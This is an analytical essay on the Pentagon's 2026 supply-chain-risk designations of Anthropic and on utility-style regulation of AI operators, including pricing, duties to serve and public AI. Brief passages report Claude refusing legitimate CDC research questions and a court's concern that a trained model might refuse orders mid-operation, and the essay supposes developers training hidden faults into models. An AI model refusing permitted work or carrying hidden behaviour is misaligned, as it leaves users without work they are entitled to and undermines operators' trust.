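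Dario Amodei negotiated for Anthropic by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be fatal. This was a claim about the product that a better model could make obsolete. His argument about surveillance was also partly about the product, because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also believed that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, a model could combine the location records and public posts of millions of people, which would once have required an impossible number of analysts. This is a view about what the law should forbid, and a supplier can't claim special expertise in that.

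On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

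Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. In private talks, he had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Department of War had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours.

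Agencies with no role in defence cut off access too, including the housing finance regulator and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The health department told its staff to work out where they depended on Claude and find alternatives. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

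Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, after the announcement, under section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code. Anthropic received notices the next day. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it didn't receive the determination behind the section 4713 notice until March 19. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

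The government's lawyers later described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid all commercial dealings with Anthropic. But he never withdrew the order, and a contractor that wanted to keep the department's business had reason to obey it anyway.

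### What counts as a supply chain risk

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, before Lin in California. It challenged the section 4713 designation before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the orders on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court reasoned that the risk of financial harm to one company counted for less than the danger of judges managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

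On August 27 Lin held the section 3252 designation unlawful. The law defines the risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Michael had argued in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic's terms met this definition because they gave the company an operational veto. Lin replied that Congress was concerned with hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and not with a supplier openly insisting on its terms. The government also argued that a company as hostile as Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way, but Lin found no evidence for this.

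On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that section 4713, which Congress passed in 2018, covers sabotage and other manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The majority read the law's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works. It wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a passage Anthropic quoted in its request for a rehearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

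The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to access a model after delivery. But Anthropic trains Claude before delivery, and that training could lead it to refuse a task during an operation, when a refusal could lead to deaths. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at another agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms.

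Lin's account makes this evidence look weaker. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation during a conversation with a software vendor. The record doesn't include the reason, and Amodei later confirmed to the department that Anthropic had no objection. The incident at the disease agency shows that Claude can refuse legitimate government work, but it is weaker evidence about a model that the department tests, before each deployment, on the kinds of task it plans to assign.

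Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe reports that she read section 4713 as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, so the designation failed under either law. The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic fell within the definition of a risk, but this appears to be a mistake, since that was the majority's conclusion. There is a good case for her reading. When a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" follows a word like "sabotage", lawyers often take it to mean something similar. Without that limit, the phrase covers a lot of ordinary manufacturing, since a truck maker that fits a speed limiter also controls how the army's trucks operate. The majority can reply that Congress chose the words "any person" eight years after it had focused on adversaries, and that a secretary must still have reasonable grounds to think national security is at risk.

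### The hearing Anthropic didn't get

Both courts found that the department had skipped steps, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. Section 3252 requires the secretary to decide that no milder measure would do and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth asserted in identical letters to six congressional committees that no milder measure would do, but he didn't discuss any alternative. Lin also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic, as an American company with substantial federal business, to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, except in an emergency.

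She thought a hearing would have helped because the department had misunderstood the technology. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic could easily have explained that it had no such access, and the government stopped defending the claim once the case reached court.

The D.C. Circuit agreed that the department hadn't followed the procedure section 4713 requires, but called the error harmless because following it wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is defensible if Hegseth based the decision on how Anthropic trains Claude, since an explanation about access would not have resolved that concern. As a general rule, though, it favours officials who have already made up their minds, and Hegseth had announced that his decision was final before the formal process began.

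### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the penalties. The government then had to show that it would have imposed them anyway. Michael's memo was Anthropic's best evidence, because he wrote that the risk had grown when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth likewise attacked the company's arrogance and ideology in his post. In months of private talks, nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news.

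The D.C. Circuit found no connection between the section 4713 designation and Anthropic's advocacy. In its view, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The timing gives this view some support. Lin stressed that the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal, but that day was also the deadline Hegseth had already set for accepting the term.

Both explanations may be partly right. The refusal is enough to explain why the department wanted a different supplier, while anger at the criticism would help explain why the government went so much further. The courts also judged different acts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed one exclusion from the department's own supply chain, whereas Lin considered a government-wide ban and an order to private companies to boycott Anthropic.

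### Where the case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

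In the meantime, both rulings are in effect. Lin's injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the related measures by other agencies. The department may still exclude Claude from its own contracts under section 4713, and it had set September 30 as the date to end all its activities involving Anthropic. Mondaq advises contractors that they need to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

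Hegseth's January rule on contract terms doesn't depend on the outcome. Even Lin held that the department may choose its AI suppliers, so it can keep asking each one for "any lawful use" and buy from those that agree.

### Permission to act lawfully

Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no such power over Anthropic's directors. An elected government has the authority to order any lawful operation, and a supplier that forbids one is substituting its own judgment for the government's. Lazar's objection to a company rewriting the rules for benefit appeals also applies here, however sensible the company's rules may be. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty soldiers face when a supplier of essential AI reserves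 control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

Michael said in a court declaration that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack can't wait for a software company to respond.

This is a strong argument for insisting on the "all lawful uses" term and dropping a supplier that rejects it. It gives much less support to the government's other actions. The department doesn't become freer to fight when a housing regulator stops using Claude, or when a boot manufacturer has to stop using it to write advertisements.

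The department had a more specific worry about subcontractors, because it could cancel its own contracts and still receive Claude inside another company's product. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already stop contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to a company that the government has barred. However, those rules exempt products sold off the shelf, and a contractor might argue that Claude is one. The rules may therefore have left a real gap, although Michael didn't mention it in his memo.

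### Terms, speech and the people under surveillance

Anthropic's argument starts from a seller's ordinary freedom to decide what it will sell. A government that dislikes the terms can bargain or buy elsewhere, as any customer can. But if it punishes a refusal with powers that no other customer has, sellers are no longer free to refuse. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage experts from openly discussing the technology's dangers. The armed forces especially need to hear from engineers who know that a model makes fatal mistakes.

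Anthropic's limits might also protect people who aren't party to the contract. An American whose records the department searches is in the same position as the Nevada claimant. She has no say over the model and may never learn that anyone used it. Where the law doesn't prohibit the department from using AI to watch her, a supplier's refusal could be the only thing that prevents it.

This protection would be fragile, though. Anthropic couldn't check whether the department obeyed, and it might give up the surveillance limit in a later negotiation, as it had given up most of the others. It also had no power over its competitors. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". If he was right, his refusal had less effect on what the department could do than on which company would supply it.

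### Capacity without intent

Neither court found that Anthropic meant harm. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation because it thought a supplier's power over a product can endanger an operation whatever the supplier's motives. This reasoning resembles the structural argument for controlling operators.

But an argument about capacity applies to every supplier, because any developer could train a hidden fault or an unexpected refusal into a model before delivering it. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. If capacity is the danger, the department should test every supplier's models, keep versions that nobody outside can alter, and have a replacement ready. It was already doing some of this with Claude. The department and its cloud providers tested each version, and nothing new went into use until the department approved it.

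The government needed another reason to single out Anthropic, and in Lin's court it said it distrusted the company. This made intent relevant again, because distrusting a supplier means predicting what it will choose to do. The D.C. Circuit relied more on Anthropic's refusal of the term, which is easier to verify than a motive. But refusing a term is poor evidence of how a model will behave. A company can prohibit a use by contract without training its model to refuse it, and a company that signs "all lawful uses" can deliver a model that refuses an order because of a quirk in its training. The department would learn more by giving Claude Gov and its rivals the same military tasks and counting the refusals.

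### The government's power over the company

The questions Pettit would ask about an operator also apply to the government. On February 27 it came close to interfering at will. Trump and Hegseth announced penalties that went well beyond the government's own purchases, before anyone had made a formal finding and without giving Anthropic a hearing. Trump also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help during the phase-out. Lin's injunction a month later showed that officials couldn't do all this with impunity.

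The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves a weaker check on the secretary. A contractor could now lose its military business without having done anything malicious, and without a hearing beforehand if the judges think one would have made no difference. A court can still ask whether the secretary's decision was reasonable, so Anthropic overstates the ruling's effect when it argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

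Each side also depended on the other. The department gave itself about six months to remove a product it called a threat, which suggests Claude had spread widely through its systems. In April, while the cases were under way, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. But the government had other suppliers, and it could withdraw its own business and also scare away Anthropic's other customers.

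Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many customers outside government, and in November it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. A small company that earned most of its income from defence contracts would probably have signed. So suppliers that are large and hard to replace can most easily resist unlawful or dangerous demands, but they also have the most power over their customers.

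Congress could decide how far the armed forces may use AI to watch Americans or to kill without a human decision. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and Anthropic couldn't trade the limits away in a negotiation. It would also answer the government's best objection to Anthropic's terms, because elected representatives would have set the limits.

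## Public utility law and other legal limits on operators

A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would settle the rules for two military uses of AI, but it would not help a benefits office whose AI supplier doubles the fee, or a software company whose supplier starts selling a competing product. American legislatures responded to similar complaints about railroads and grain warehouses in the nineteenth century by placing special duties on those businesses.

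### From grain elevators to power companies

In the 1870s, Midwestern farmers sent much of their grain east through Chicago, where it passed through tall warehouses called elevators. Nine firms ran the elevators and agreed on their charges every year, until Illinois set a maximum. An elevator owner named Munn argued that the limit deprived him of property without due process. The Supreme Court upheld it seven to two on March 1, 1877, as a teaching text from Oxford University Press recounts.

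In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois*, Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that property becomes "clothed with a public interest" when its owner uses it in a way that affects the community at large, a principle he took from the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale. The owner may stop using it that way, but until then must accept public control. Waite's argument was structural in the same sense as the case for controlling AI operators, because he didn't have to show that Munn was greedy or dishonest. Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that the public has an interest in almost every business, and that Waite's test would let a legislature fix any price it liked.

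The U.S. Supreme Court followed Waite's principle in 1892, when it upheld a New York law that capped the charge for handling grain at five eighths of a cent a bushel. In 1934, in a case about the price of milk, it stopped trying to define a closed list of businesses whose prices could be regulated. American legislatures can therefore regulate the price of an AI service without proving that AI is a utility. A company could still sue if the regulated price were too low. *The Public Law of Public Utilities* describes a special constitutional right to challenge regulation, which rests on a distinction that courts have otherwise rejected.

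The main complaint about railroads was favouritism. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Standard Oil secretly received rebates of up to 50% while farmers and small businesses paid the full rate. Railroads also charged more per mile for short trips than for long ones. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required reasonable rates, banned this kind of discrimination and made railroads publish their prices. In 1906 Congress separated railroads from coal mining, because a railroad that owned a mine had a reason to treat other mines badly. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) traces both ideas through later laws on banks and telephones.

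States commonly gave one electric company a territory and in return required it to serve everyone there at a price that a state commission approved. An essay on the history site Bunk recounts how holding companies that owned many local utilities evaded or bought out some of these regulators. A seven-year federal investigation that began in 1928 led to a law restricting the holding companies. The essay nevertheless concludes that the model worked, because the electricity network grew explosively, if unevenly.

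Utility law later fell out of favour. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and much of the railroad and trucking industries in 1980, and many economists came to see utility regulation as appropriate only for natural monopolies, markets that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. In 2018 the law professor K. Sabeel Rahman, in *The New Utilities*, argued for reviving utility regulation's older, broader purpose of controlling private power. A companion article, *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (2018), treats big banks, internet platforms and the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, as cases of one problem, "arbitrary and unaccountable control over basic infrastructure".

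Rahman proposed separating essential services from a company's other businesses, imposing duties such as fair pricing, and creating public alternatives. His worry about arbitrary control is close to Pettit's about domination. His worry also applies to companies with a few competitors, such as the AI operators.

### Which layers resemble a utility

Sitaraman describes the legal test as one of family resemblance, so a business can qualify without having every feature. Utilities usually supply an input to other activities. They usually sell a service, which is harder to resell than a good, so the provider has more control over each user. Something also limits competition, such as high fixed costs, a network that becomes more valuable as more people join, or the cost of switching providers. Sitaraman calls a firm a "functional monopoly" if it faces rivals in general but has an effective monopoly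 over some of its users.

The four layers of AI differ on each of these features.

| Layer | An input to other activities? | A service? | What limits competition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | No. The buyer owns the chip and can keep using or resell it | Very few designers and makers, and one supplier of the most advanced production machines | Partial fit. Equal treatment of buyers makes sense during shortages |
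| Cloud | Yes | Yes | Three dominant companies, expensive data centres, high switching costs | Strong fit |
| Models | Yes, for business customers | Yes when rented, less so when the customer downloads the weights | Expensive training and some costly exits, but several rivals and changing leaders | Fit for customers who can't readily leave, weaker for others |
| Applications | Sometimes, but many serve a final use | Yes | Usually little, except where a public body has built its procedures around one product | Usually no fit. Rules for the particular field, such as benefits or hiring, suit them better |

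The case for public utility regulation is strongest for cloud computing. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 policy brief by Sitaraman and Narechania, describes a market dominated by the same three companies. Computing capacity is also fairly uniform and easy to meter. Nie and her colleagues add that some states have had legal trouble treating search engines and social networks as common carriers, businesses that must carry everyone's traffic, because those services tailor what they show to each user. The same problem could arise for AI models, which also tailor their answers.

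Leadership among models has been less stable. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, cite estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to models fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 27% by 2025, when Anthropic led with 40% and Google had 21%. They reply that a series of short monopolies may harm application companies more than a lasting one, since a few months' advantage can decide which start-ups survive. That is plausible for a start-up with little cash, but a state agency is affected more by the cost of switching than by changes in which company leads.

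The table leaves out data, which may deserve a row of its own. In *Public Utility for What*, the law professor Julie Cohen argues that the dominant companies' very large datasets are becoming infrastructure, and that regulators have focused too much on the models.

Mallet (2026) rejects such comparisons as an "analogy trap". He argues that some advanced AI systems have become centres of power in their own right, and that the law should treat them as a new kind of actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. Such a category could obscure the role of the company that trains a model, sells it and decides when to retire it. But Mallet's objection identifies a limit of utility law. If a model interprets ambiguous statutes against claimants in every benefits office, the operator has treated its customers, the offices, equally, so an equal-service rule would not help the claimants.

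### Equal treatment and the duty to serve

A non-discrimination duty requires an operator to serve similar customers on similar terms, so it cannot favour friends, investors or its own products. Ramzanali and Rajan illustrate the need for this duty with Windsurf, a start-up that makes a tool for writing software. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later Anthropic, whose Claude models many Windsurf customers used, gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off access to some of those models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, explained that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sells its own programming tool, Claude Code. OpenAI never completed the purchase, but frustrated users had already begun to leave Windsurf.

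The proposed rule would bar unreasonable differences in access, price, speed and quality between similarly situated customers, including the operator's own applications. Operators could still charge more for faster service, and could refuse to serve hostile states, unlawful uses, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make much the same proposal in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*.

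Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Their claim depends on whether a company that a competitor is about to buy is "similarly situated" to one that isn't. Anthropic could argue that it isn't, because the new owner might use Claude's answers to train a competing model, a concern OpenAI later raised about Cursor. A regulator could require Anthropic to show a real risk of copying and to try contractual safeguards before cutting off a customer. Without such a requirement, companies could use this argument to justify most cutoffs motivated by commercial grudges.

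Equal prices are also easier to require than to check. Suppose an operator charges every programming tool $60 per user a month for its model, including its own tool, and then sells its own tool for $50. Competitors that match the price lose money on every user. The operator's tool also loses money, but only in the accounts, because its fee goes to another part of the same company. To catch this, a regulator would have to audit the operator's internal costs, which is expensive and slow.

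A duty to serve goes further and requires a business to accept everyone who pays and follows reasonable rules, so it can't turn a customer away without a good reason. English courts placed this duty on innkeepers as early as the fourteenth century. In January 2021, after supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying that Parler couldn't effectively remove posts that incited violence. Nie and her colleagues think a private company shouldn't make such a decision alone. A duty to serve might still have let Amazon drop Parler, but Amazon would have had to persuade someone else that its reason was good enough.

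The duty can also cover how a service ends. Since 1920 American railroads have needed federal permission to abandon a line, and telephone companies need it before they discontinue service to a community. A similar rule for AI might require an operator to keep an old model available until the public agencies that depend on it had tested a replacement. This would help Nevada's claimants more than most access rules would, because it would reduce the risk that a hurried change of model alters how they are treated. But the operator would have to run old models on scarce chips, and other customers would probably face higher prices or slower service.

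### Easier exit and separate ownership

Interoperability rules require companies to make their systems work with those of competitors. American regulators, for example, made telephone companies let customers keep their numbers, so people could switch companies without telling everyone a new number. In AI, such rules could require common formats for requests, stored conversations and records of use. They could also limit the fees that cloud companies charge to move data out. These fees are hard to explain by cost alone, because the large cloud companies don't charge separately for moving data in.

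Such rules limit how much an operator can profit from the customer's cost of leaving. In the earlier illustration, common formats that cut the agency's switching cost from $3 million to $2 million would lower the highest annual fee it would tolerate from $2 million to about $1.67 million. The agency would still have to test the new model and retrain its staff. Standards may also delay new features, because the common interface may lag behind them and companies may have to hold a feature back until the others can support it.

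Structural separation bars a company that controls one layer from competing in another that depends on it. The company keeps its discretion but loses one motive for misusing it. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator would separate cloud computing from AI models and applications, so that Google, for example, could not own both its cloud business and Gemini. It cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that one large cloud company gave a big AI developer it had partnered with priority over a start-up in access to scarce chips. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* also calls for divestment, along with a dedicated regulator.

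Sitaraman and Narechania think separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment, because an official only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. Deciding which businesses to separate is harder. The proposed rule would leave out computing that a company builds for its own use, so a developer could avoid it by building data centres and renting none of them out. The rule also wouldn't have affected Anthropic's decision about Windsurf, because it would have to separate models from applications as well.

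Separating cloud services would sacrifice whatever companies gain from designing chips, data centres and models together. High Scalability's blog post *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* denies that separation would solve any problem. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator replies to investors that a forced sale exchanges one asset for another, and that a separate cloud company might be worth more because it could win customers who avoid buying from a competitor. However, the companies could have split voluntarily if that gain were obvious, and none of the three has.

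### Setting the price

Price control removes an operator's freedom to charge whatever a dependent customer will bear. Regulators of electricity and water commonly start from a formula:

allowed revenue = costs + (permitted return × invested capital)

Suppose an AI operator has invested $20 billion and has yearly costs of $6 billion, including depreciation. If the regulator permits an 8% return on the investment, the operator may collect $6 billion plus $1.6 billion, or $7.6 billion a year. If its customers use 1,000 trillion tokens a year, the average price is $7.60 per million tokens.

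Each number in this calculation is hard to settle. Suppose the $6 billion includes $2 billion a year for chips that cost $12 billion, because the regulator expects them to last six years. If better chips make them uneconomic after three, the yearly charge should have been $4 billion. With the capital figure unchanged, allowed revenue would have been $9.6 billion and the price $9.60. Under the six-year assumption, half the purchase price, or $6 billion, would still be uncollected after three years. Either customers would pay for chips that nobody used, or investors would take the loss and demand a higher return next time.

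Chips have improved fast enough to make this a practical problem. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) reports an estimate that Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performed three times as well as its 2020 predecessor. A power line can last for decades, so an electricity regulator who misjudges its life by three years makes a proportionally much smaller error than a regulator who does the same with a chip.

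The number of tokens is no easier to predict. If better software let the same machines produce 2,000 trillion tokens at the same total cost, the correct price would be $3.80, and an operator still charging the approved $7.60 would collect twice its allowed revenue. Frequent reviews would correct this but would take away the operator's reward for becoming more efficient. The operator could also charge the approved price per token but give customers less for their money, by sending requests to a smaller model or making answers longer.

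The formula can also encourage an operator to build too much. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a company has a reason to invest more than it needs when its permitted return exceeds what its investors require. If investors would accept 6%, every extra billion dollars of capital costs the operator $60 million a year and lets it collect $80 million. An unneeded $5 billion data centre would raise allowed revenue by $400 million and the price to $8.00, before counting its running costs, without producing any more tokens. If the permitted return is below what investors require, the operator has a reason to invest too little, and customers face shortages.

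Early electricity companies had the same incentive, which helped spread the network. Overbuilding in AI could put costs on people who never use the service. Nie and her colleagues report that energy bills could rise by up to 25% in areas with many data centres, such as northern Virginia.

These difficulties are greatest for models, whose quality changes constantly. A regulator could more easily control the hourly rent for a specified chip. It could also require operators to publish uniform prices without setting those prices itself, which would at least let a small housing office see whether it was paying more than a bank for the same thing.

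### What public providers have delivered

Governments can also offer a service, as they do with libraries and parcel post. This gives private operators' customers an alternative, though it doesn't directly reduce the operators' power. Public Knowledge's *Public AI White Paper* (2024) defines public AI by affordable access for everyone, ultimate public control over development, and a commitment to keep what it produces permanently available. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's summary of its own research, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, identifies government-led programmes in nine countries.

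India's public computing programme is among the better documented. The government started the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) over five years. By January 2026 it was offering affordable access to more than 38,000 graphics processors, the main chips used for AI, and had a secure cluster of 3,000 for strategic purposes, according to Business Standard's *AI infra must be resilient, self-regulated to manage risks* (2026). Start-ups, universities, researchers and students can use the shared chips. In BestMediaInfo's *Vaishnaw outlines India’s five-layer AI stack*, the minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls computing a public good and promises another 20,000 chips. He also says that India has launched several models of its own and that small, specialised models can serve over 90% of uses.

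The amount of computing India offers its researchers and start-ups is a real achievement for a young programme, but it is modest beside private capacity. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an estimate that Microsoft might need more than 20,000 servers with eight chips each to offer ChatGPT to all users of its Bing search engine. That is over 160,000 chips for one product, four times what India offers, although chips of different generations aren't strictly comparable. Vaishnaw claims that the Indian models have "stood the ground" against the world's best, but he is a minister judging his own programme.

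India also remains dependent on others in several ways. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* explains that approved computing companies supply the programme with chips from abroad, so foreign manufacturers and export rules still affect it. In July 2026 the government approved 1.275 trillion rupees, about twelve times the AI budget, to build up the country's semiconductor industry. It has ordered 5,000 of a further 10,000 processors and plans to approve particular AI models for use in government offices, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. Approval could help those offices compare suppliers, but whoever compiles the list of approved models would also decide which companies the offices may choose from.

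In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model, along with its weights, training methods and documentation. A benefits office could run it without the risk that a private developer would withdraw it. At 70 billion parameters, Apertus is far smaller than the leading models, so it is a better substitute for them in routine work than in the most demanding tasks.

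Sitaraman notes in *Public Options* that public programmes involve trade-offs over state capacity, dependence on companies, competition, national security and equity. There is good evidence that such programmes can provide chips and models, but little evidence yet that they have led private operators to lower prices or change terms. A public provider would also have discretion. If the agency that runs the model answers to the same governor as the agency that decides appeals, a claimant may have less protection than she would with an outside supplier.

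### Objections to utility rules

Disruptive Competition Project's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, which presents the technology industry's case, says that utility regulation replaces competition. It also says that the range of businesses people regard as utilities has shrunk over time and has never included websites, search engines or social media. The historical point is fair, but legislatures have added industries to that range before. The point about competition applies more to price control and exclusive territories than to interoperability requirements, which exist to help competitors.

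Critics also expect regulation to slow innovation. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that it can speed innovation up, because a start-up is more likely to build on a model or cloud service if the supplier can't suddenly exclude it. They also respond to the worry that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the industry's basic layers are fairly stable. The stability of the cloud market supports this argument, but it is weaker for models. A rule written around the leading model developers of 2023 would have missed Anthropic's rise. A permanent neutrality rule could also discourage investment if developers expect to profit from applications that run best on their own models.

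Whether AI models are a natural monopoly depends largely on how much of their cost is fixed. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion a year and the whole market uses 1,000 trillion tokens. A sole supplier would need to charge $1 per million tokens to cover training, and two suppliers with half the market each would need to charge $2. Customers might pay the extra dollar to have a second supplier, since its model might not reject the same applicants. If serving customers costs much more than training, the saving from having one supplier matters even less. But the law of utilities never required a natural monopoly. Medieval innkeepers had to accept travellers even in towns with several inns, because a traveller arriving at nightfall needed the inn in front of him.

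The risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, has better historical support. Between 1938 and 1978 the board that regulated American airlines admitted no new major carriers, which protected the existing ones. Sitaraman and Narechania include licences among the tools for regulating AI, partly to ensure safety and prevent wasteful investment. Established companies could use those licences to keep out competitors, and they can afford more lawyers and lobbyists. The risk of capture is a reason to prefer rules that leave officials little to decide, such as a ban on fees for moving data, over licences and detailed price reviews. It is also a reason to apply any licences that safety requires to dangerous capabilities rather than to a company's business plan.

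Officials who can set an operator's revenue can use that power to threaten the operator. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes it easy to imagine a government suggesting that a price review would go better if a company dropped its objection to some use. An independent commission and prompt court review would reduce this danger, but a commission's independence isn't secure. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest the Federal Trade Commission as one body that could write a neutrality rule. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members without citing any of the grounds for removal in its statute. A narrow statute that customers could enforce in court would give officials less to bargain with.

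A duty to serve also conflicts with the need to refuse dangerous uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that companies supplying computing should help enforce AI regulation by securing their systems and keeping records. A cloud company can't easily do this while ignoring what customers use its service for, as a telephone company does. Older utilities faced a milder version of this conflict. Innkeepers could turn away a violent guest, and railroads could refuse badly packed explosives.

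The outcome then depends on who defines the danger. If the operator decides alone, it can describe almost any unwelcome customer as a risk. If the customer decides, the result is something like the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term, which in effect obliges the operator to serve any legal use. A regulator could instead define the categories of dangerous use and legally require the procedure suggested earlier, in which the operator suspends service first and an outsider reviews the decision soon afterwards. Reviewers would sometimes have to see secret evidence, but a customer such as a hospital's security team could at least appeal.

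### Laws on safety and laws on access

European law goes further than American law on access. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers of cloud services leave on no more than two months' notice and normally gives the provider 30 days to complete the move. From January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. Companies that rent out basic computing must also help the customer get comparable results from the new provider. The Act probably also covers rented AI models, as a kind of cloud service. If so, an agency that switched suppliers could take its data and instructions but couldn't demand a copy of the old supplier's model.

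The Digital Markets Act is meant to stop large platforms from abusing their position. It applies to services that the European Commission has designated as gateways between businesses and consumers. Their owners may not, for example, rank their own products above competitors' or use business customers' private data to compete with them. The Commission can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The Act covers search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models as a separate category. An operator can therefore fall under the Act because it owns a search engine, while a developer that only sells access to a model may fall outside it. The Commission's first designations included no cloud services, but in November 2025 it began investigating whether to add Amazon's and Microsoft's.

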